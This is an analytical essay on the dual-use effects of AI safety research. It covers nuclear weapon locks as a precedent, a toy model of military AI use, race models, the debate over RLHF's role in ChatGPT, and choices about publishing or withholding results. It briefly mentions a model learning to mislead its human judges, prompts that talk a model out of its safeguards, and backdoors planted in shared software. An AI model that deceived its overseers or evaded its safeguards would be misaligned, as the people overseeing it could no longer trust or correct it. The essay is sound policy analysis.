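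President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that by 1 May 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume, on conditions that included giving the locks top priority, starting with those for the Jupiter missile. Five weeks later, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including American forces' weapons.

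This fits the reliability argument well, since Kennedy held weapons back for lack of control and released them once he expected to have it. But he decided to resume shipments before making that commitment, and many weapons were already in Europe without locks. Commanders also wanted NATO's own forces to be able to strike Soviet targets, so he might have resumed shipments anyway.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A lock doesn't help a bomb reach its target or explode, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that safety devices would make weapons less ready for use. Preference learning, however, can make a model more obedient and more useful in the same round of training, so alignment may widen use more than the locks did.

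The United States also had to decide whether to help its rivals control their weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. But in the 1990s the United States declined to share such technology with China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that such decisions depend partly on how complex the technology is. A general description may be enough to share a simple idea, but sharing a complex system requires engineers to pass on know-how by working together, which takes trust and risks exposing the donor's own designs.

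RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent of the locks to AI. It warns that technical help with safety could also advance China's capabilities, and suggests that risk management and incident reporting may be safer subjects. Its reason for helping at all is that a safer rival makes the United States safer too. The reliability argument leaves out this benefit. People who would be hurt by an accidental launch gain from better control, even if that control also makes the other side more willing to deploy its weapons.

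### When fewer accidents per use mean more accidents

A small model shows when wider use outweighs greater safety. Suppose an army would never use an AI system that caused an accident in 10% of uses, but would use a perfect one 10,000 times a year. Between those points, use rises in a straight line as the risk of an accident, p, falls:

uses = 10,000 × (1 − p/0.10)

The expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by p. But a system can also do harm when it works exactly as ordered, for example in an unlawful attack. Let m be the average harm of this kind per use, measured in accidents. Total harm is then

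uses × (p + m)

If m is 0.02, the deliberate harm from 50 uses equals the harm from one accident.

| Accident risk per use | Uses | Accidents | Total harm, m = 0.02 | Total harm, m = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 2,000 | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| 6% | 4,000 | 240 | 320 | 640 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 350 | 750 |
| 4% | 6,000 | 240 | 360 | 840 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 320 | 960 |
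| 0% | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

As the system's risk falls from 10% to 5%, accidents rise from zero to 250, because use grows faster than the risk falls. Further improvements reduce accidents. In general, if research halves the risk, accidents increase only if use more than doubles.

The turning point depends on deliberate harm, m. With m at 0.02, total harm keeps rising as the risk falls, until the risk reaches 4%. With m at 0.10, total harm never falls, and a perfectly reliable system does the most harm. Someone who expects an army to use AI mainly for lawful defence will choose a low m, and someone who expects aggression or repression will choose a high one. Much of the disagreement about reliability research is therefore about who will use the systems, which better engineering cannot settle.

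The table also assumes that every use adds to what the army would otherwise have done. When the risk falls from 8% to 5%, the army uses the system 3,000 more times and has 90 more accidents. But if all 3,000 uses replace operations planned by people, with an accident risk of 6%, they prevent 180 accidents, and the total falls by 90. The total stays the same if half of the extra uses are replacements. This is the best case for reliability research, because an AI system that spots a civilian whom a tired officer would have missed can prevent an unlawful strike.

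An army in a hurry may use an AI system about as much however reliable it is. If it used the system 5,000 times regardless of the risk, cutting the accident risk per use from 8% to 4% would reduce accidents from 400 to 200 without adding any uses. So if the Iran war shows that armed forces will use AI before it is reliable, that weakens the claim that safety research widens military use and strengthens the case that the research saves lives.

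The numbers in the model are invented. Applying the model to a real army would require that army's accident rates and evidence of how its use of AI changes when those rates fall. Armed forces do not publish either.

### Rivals and safety races

The model above has only one army, but in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competitors that each divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety spending determines the probability of a disaster, and performance spending determines how competitive each one is. The researchers use a computer to find the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

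Better safety methods can also make matters worse between rivals because a competitor that can reach the same level of safety for less money may spend the savings on performance, or accept more danger elsewhere. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes. An army might similarly respond to a more reliable targeting system by giving its officers less time to check each target. It would then use the system more often and have more accidents per use than if officers had kept the time they had before.

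GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* is a tool for exploring such races. It starts from a hypothetical breakthrough, known to every relevant company and government, that lets developers align many AI systems, but not all, with little loss of performance. The question is whether the breakthrough makes AI systems safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that people also need to consider how to deploy and govern that research.

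*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reviews earlier models, which suggest that the danger depends on what competitors know about capabilities and how far ahead the leader is. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising the more safety-conscious competitor does not reliably reduce risk unless that competitor is much more safety-conscious than its rivals. Helping the more careful side to win may therefore not make military AI safer. But these models deal with a disaster from developing a dangerous technology, not with repeated accidents in a war, and their results depend on parameters that the researchers chose.

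Slowing the race avoids much of this tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that measures to reduce competition could lower the risks from both misaligned AI and deliberate misuse. They think other rules, such as mandatory outside risk assessments before deployment, might do the same. In the model above, such measures would limit both the number of uses and the risk of each. They would also require armed forces to accept the kind of delay that Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to remove.

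### The record for reliability

The last row below has no rung because greater willingness to deploy is an effect of a transfer, and no one has shown how much of it alignment research caused.

| What moved | Giver and recipient | Origin by aim | Origin by funder | Flow | Highest rung shown | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for assessing alignment | Safety researchers, to Browne and Bailey | Safety | Mixed | Safety to military by aim | Cited | The proposed readiness criteria | Whether any armed service uses them |
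| Requirement for reliable, steerable and controllable AI | US government, to AI suppliers | Military | US government | Military to safety, only if safety researchers take it up | None shown | Council on Foreign Relations; Kane and Chaudhry | The wording of contracts, and whether anyone enforces it |
| Greater reliability, inside general models | Safety researchers, through AI companies, to armed forces | Safety, with wider use in mind | AI companies | Safety to military by aim | Unknown | Claude's use in Maven; the Pentagon's stated requirements | Whether forces would have deployed less reliable models just as widely |

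## Estimating what the research changed, and deciding what to publish or share

Citations, contracts and software records can show that an army or a company uses a safety technique, but not how much it would have lost without it. Estimating that loss is a separate task, and anyone deciding whether to publish a new technique has to do it in advance.

### How to estimate a counterfactual effect

The estimate depends on who else would have produced the result, how much later, and how much the recipient gained in the meantime compared with its best substitute. In symbols,

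effect = G × s × D

Here G is the recipient's yearly gain from the technique, s is the share of that gain it would have lost by using the best substitute, and D is the number of years before someone else would have supplied an equivalent. If any of these is close to zero, so is the effect.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps people misuse it. Attackers can get the same knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves, learning it from other attackers or reading someone else's paper. Publication therefore most helps people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A leading AI company can often discover the result itself, and a small armed group often lacks the skill to apply it. A defence contractor that adapts other people's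 models is probably in the zone.

The effect of EdgeRunner AI's use of the Inspect software to measure refusals is easy to estimate. The transfer is well documented, but its effect was probably small. At least one free alternative existed, Singapore's Project Moonshot, and government safety institutes used both tools in a joint testing exercise, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Without Inspect, the company would probably have spent some extra engineering time but still completed its study.

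### Christiano's defence of RLHF

RLHF is a much harder case, and people who know the work well have argued about it in public. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), about two months after ChatGPT was released.

Christiano wrote that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in the approach's deeper problems, such as a model learning to mislead its judges. He wanted a basic version working so that people could study those problems and build better methods on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

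He gave several replies to the charge that RLHF sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Finally, he said that if AI had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated it for longer and then caught up more abruptly. This last reply is the weakest, since it could excuse almost any acceleration. It also assumes that people would rush to catch up, and one commenter objected that they could decide not to.

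In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI progress, but not among the top ten. He put the acceleration at "a few tenths of a percent" from 2017 to 2020 and thought it might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days, though he called these figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

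### The critics' replies

The most detailed reply came in the comments from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. Between the two releases, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka put the gap between the releases at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

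Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought there was a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Users in the thread disagreed about this. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

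Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney and notorious for its hostile replies in early 2023, as a natural experiment. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the best substitute for RLHF had produced a chatbot that Habryka considered economically unviable. One commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence because how it was trained is a guess. But another commenter usefully suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers while doing much more to prevent bad ones, which would matter to a company worried about its reputation.

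The two came closer once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought 8 to 16, partly because the new money would go more directly into advanced AI and partly because Google and Microsoft might race each other.

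Neither of these estimates can be compared with Christiano's "few days", which was about his own research. An estimate for RLHF research also has to account for how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, and how likely it is that OpenAI would have lacked the method without the safety researchers.

Christiano also objected that if every cause of the AI boom got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the boom itself. Another commenter explained that counterfactual effects don't have to add up to the total. If a company needed both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company. Such estimates can help someone decide what to do, but they can't be used to divide up blame.

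### A worked example

The example below estimates how much extra AI investment resulted from RLHF being available when ChatGPT appeared rather than later. The ranges draw on the dispute, but the middle values are rough judgements.

The middle value for G, the extra investment per year, is Habryka's estimate of $10 billion. The top value is $15 billion, because he raised his estimate by half after an analyst reported that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. The bottom value for s reflects Christiano's view that imitation would have had a very similar effect, and the top value reflects Habryka's view that RLHF was responsible for at least half. For D, Christiano expected the public to realise how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, about four months after ChatGPT's release. The top value is roughly the interval in which Habryka saw no independent RLHF team.

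With all three inputs at their middle values, the effect is $10 billion × 25% × 1 year, or $2.5 billion. The last two columns change one input at a time.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Effect with low value | Effect with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra investment per year (G) | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Share lost with the best substitute (s) | 10% | 25% | 60% | $1.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
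| Delay (D) | 4 months | 12 months | 30 months | $0.8 billion | $6.3 billion |

Setting all the inputs low gives about $0.2 billion, and setting them all high gives $22.5 billion. The delay affects the estimate most, closely followed by the quality of the substitute. The size of the investment, which took up much of the argument, affects it least.

Converting the money into time changes the answer at least eightfold, more than any input in the table. Christiano thought that a 2% to 5% rise in a single year's investment would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks for a similar sum, but included the effects of a race. At those rates, $2.5 billion would bring powerful AI forward by either less than two days or two to four weeks.

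Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty about s by training two versions of the same base model, one with RLHF and one by imitation, and letting users compare them. The history of the method helps estimate D. Other groups had published the same basic approach before 2017, and the Army's Deep TAMER appeared about three months after the paper by Christiano and his colleagues, so the idea would probably not have stayed unused for long. Getting it to work on language models took longer. Christiano tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it was not promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed the first such project in 2019, after building much of the necessary infrastructure.

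### If someone else would have done it anyway

One critic in the thread argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and was otherwise harmful because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner" matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

He is right, but replaceability reduces the benefits as well as the harms. If another team would have produced RLHF a year later, safety researchers would also have had it a year later. Whether the research did more good than harm then depends on what each side did with the extra year. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3, and that methods like debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. Safety researchers therefore could not use much of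 their head start, which probably weakens his case more than the $10 billion does.

Christiano thinks the better argument for a negative effect is about people rather than the technique, since safety-minded researchers helped to train language models in the first place. Someone who accepts that argument should count staff as well as papers when estimating how much safety research contributed to capability work.

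### Is the crowd only ten?

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner argues that the crowd working on any particular problem is much smaller than the whole AI field. Many researchers assume that their work makes no difference to capabilities because so many other people work on AI. There were perhaps 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, dealt with robustness in deep learning, so one good paper on that problem would be a fiftieth of the total. Many of those papers offered tricks for present-day products, whereas an alignment researcher would want the kind of robustness that a superintelligent system needs. Steiner guesses that this reduces the effective crowd to about ten.

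Narrowing the crowd to one problem is sound, but the count is too low. ICML is one of several large conferences, and companies do not publish everything. If the true output was four times as large, there were 200 papers rather than 50. The last step, from 50 to 10, assumes that one paper in five is relevant, but Steiner reports no count to support this. Applying the same fraction to 200 papers gives a crowd of 40.

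In a simple model, equally able groups all look for the same result, luck decides who finds it first, and the field takes 24 months on average to find it. With N groups, removing one raises the average to 24 × N/(N − 1) months.

| Groups | Expected delay if one drops out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 months |
| 40 | 19 days |
| 1,000 | Less than a day |

Those figures apply before anyone has succeeded. Once one group of ten has the result, the other nine will need another 27 months on average, so withholding a finished result can matter far more than declining to start the work. The 27 months is an upper estimate, because real groups read the same papers and often get the same result at about the same time.

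Steiner's figure of ten percent is compatible with Christiano's few tenths of a percent, because Steiner was estimating a share of the progress on one narrow problem and Christiano a share of all AI progress. A safety researcher can greatly affect one technique while barely affecting the field as a whole.

### Publish, delay, share, withhold or do something else

Full publication lets other safety researchers use a result and find its mistakes. It makes most sense when the people who might misuse the result could easily get it elsewhere, or when defenders can use it better than attackers can. Computer-security researchers often favour disclosure for the second reason, since a software company can usually repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI. They compare AI with the case of a 2003 paper that showed how to work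 out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

A team can also publish only part of its work, such as the main finding without the code, data, trained model or easy-to-use tool. This stops people who could run a tool but not build one from using the work, at least until someone else builds the tool.

Delaying a release is useful if someone will use the time to repair a system or prepare a defence. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. Their release shows that a delay can fail, but it doesn't show that every attacker would have made the same effort.

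Sharing with selected parties suits material that testers need but the public doesn't. For example, a University of Washington team designed the model Grover to generate disinformation so that others could learn to detect it. The team at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. How well this kind of sharing works depends on the checks on who asks and what they do with the material.

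Steiner says that researchers should mainly avoid work that would be bad for others to know about, and treats withholding a finished result as a last resort. Withholding makes sense when researchers learn something unexpected during the project. Choosing another project at the start leaves no secret to protect, but it also gives up the whole benefit of the first one.

Researchers often justify publication by saying that someone else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision, because if every group relies on it, all of them publish. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for groups that might follow a common norm, but holding back achieves little if the other group is a company or an army that will ignore the norm.

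### Differential technology development

Funders face the same problem across many projects. Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence*, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed it for researchers and policymakers in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. They compare it to the way people have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies to limit climate change.

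The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), suggests advancing defensive technologies, safety technologies and safer substitutes, while delaying or halting technologies that increase risk. This requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink et al judge that both are sometimes possible.

The policy depends on knowing which way techniques flow. Suppose a grant brings a protective method forward by six months, but companies also use the method to build dangerous systems sooner. If those systems arrive one month sooner, protection gains five months relative to them. If they arrive eight months sooner, it loses two. A funder who relies on the label "safety research" would approve the grant in either case.

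Transfers from capability work to safety matter too, because safety researchers study strong models and use them as tools. Slowing capability work therefore also slows some safety work. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. If he is right, a year's delay in capabilities gives safety researchers less than a year of useful extra work.

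### What rival states could share

The direction of technology transfer is most sensitive when the recipient is a rival state. American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of such cooperation. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. They judge four areas of research against these risks and find two, verification and shared protocols, less risky.

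Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The method can be limited to confirming what both sides already know, so it need not reveal or add any capability. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed surveillance flights over other members' territory but limited the resolution of the sensors. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a state that helped to design the method could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people to find flaws.

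Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly contain what everyone already knows, although states may try to skew them in their own favour.

Evaluations are riskier because they often include ways to get the best performance from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into products. A state can also use a test of a dangerous ability as a development target. Tests of bias or false statements are much less risky. The main worries about shared infrastructure are that a partner will use the computing power for other purposes or tamper with the system.

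These are expert judgements, not measurements of what earlier cooperation gave away. They also leave out the benefits, so they can't show which area is most worth sharing. Many verification methods are still at an early stage, so states may have the least to offer in the area that is safest to share.

### A short dual-use assessment

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that technical papers on alignment routinely include a short assessment of dual-use risks, covering whether the technique makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. They don't regard a higher risk of misuse as sufficient reason to abandon a technique, since the technique may reduce other risks by more.

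Their discussion of access suggests that an assessment should include what access a technique requires. Anyone who can type a prompt can try to talk a model out of its safeguards, but RLHF requires the ability to retrain the model, and steering requires access to its activations. A technique that only the developer can apply is less useful to a criminal, but it may be very useful to a government that controls the developer. A good assessment would also estimate what likely users already have, how much sooner they would get the technique if it were released, and what safety research would lose if the team held it back.

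Such assessments could easily become a formality. When Anthropic's researchers published their method of training models from written principles, they warned that it could be misused. They may have been right to publish, but a sentence of warning does not show how they weighed the risk. Christiano points out that researchers are likely to underestimate the dangers of their own work, both because they are attached to it and because the least worried people choose to do it. An outside reader should therefore check the assessment, preferably before the project begins.

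### Two projects compared

Suppose one team is developing a way to prove how much computing power a developer used to train a model, without revealing the model itself. Another team is building an agent that gets the best possible performance from language models in simulated cyberattacks, so that testers can see how dangerous the models are. The delays in the table are guesses.

| Question | Proof of computing power | Attack agent |
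|---|---|---|
| Who else might use it? | Regulators and treaty inspectors | Criminals, military cyber units and AI developers |
| How soon would others produce it? | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 12 months |
| What would a harmful user gain? | Very little, unless it exposes a data centre's security | Little for an expert team, more for a less skilled one |
| What would withholding cost? | Nearly everything, since rivals will not trust a secret method | Little, if testers have the agent and the public has the scores |
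| Best option | Publish, and develop it openly | Publish the scores and share the agent with vetted testers |

The attack agent deserves caution because attackers already use tools first designed for red-teaming, and Booz Allen found that cheap added software can bring weaker models close to the leading model's performance. Publishing the agent would help defenders less than attackers, since defenders can learn most of what they need from the scores.

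The team can then check whether its choice would change anywhere within the range. If others would build the attack agent within a month, withholding it achieves little but also does little harm. If they would take a year, withholding it could matter a great deal. Restricted sharing is reasonable in both cases, so the team needn't spend long refining its estimate. The choice would change if defenders needed the agent itself to protect their networks and the team had no practical way to vet them.

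### Common errors

Counting citations as harm is a mistake. A tally of military citations would count Deep TAMER against the 2017 preference-learning paper, even though Deep TAMER used a different method, and would miss an army that buys a finished model without citing any research.

Another error is to ignore the benefits lost by withholding research. A researcher who lists only the possible harms will find a reason to withhold almost anything. It is much easier to imagine a criminal using a published method than an accident that happened because a safety team never saw it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave scientific progress, economic growth and other benefits unrelated to security out of their framework, and say that it should therefore not settle a publication policy by itself.

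The third error is to assume that secrecy will last. Steiner warns that hoarded secrets lose value quickly. Other groups may reproduce a result, as the Brown students did with GPT-2, and staff take what they know to new employers. Irving went from OpenAI's RLHF team to DeepMind, and other OpenAI staff went to Anthropic. If a secret will probably last six months, a team should assume that withholding it gives at most six months of protection, even if other groups would take years to discover it independently.
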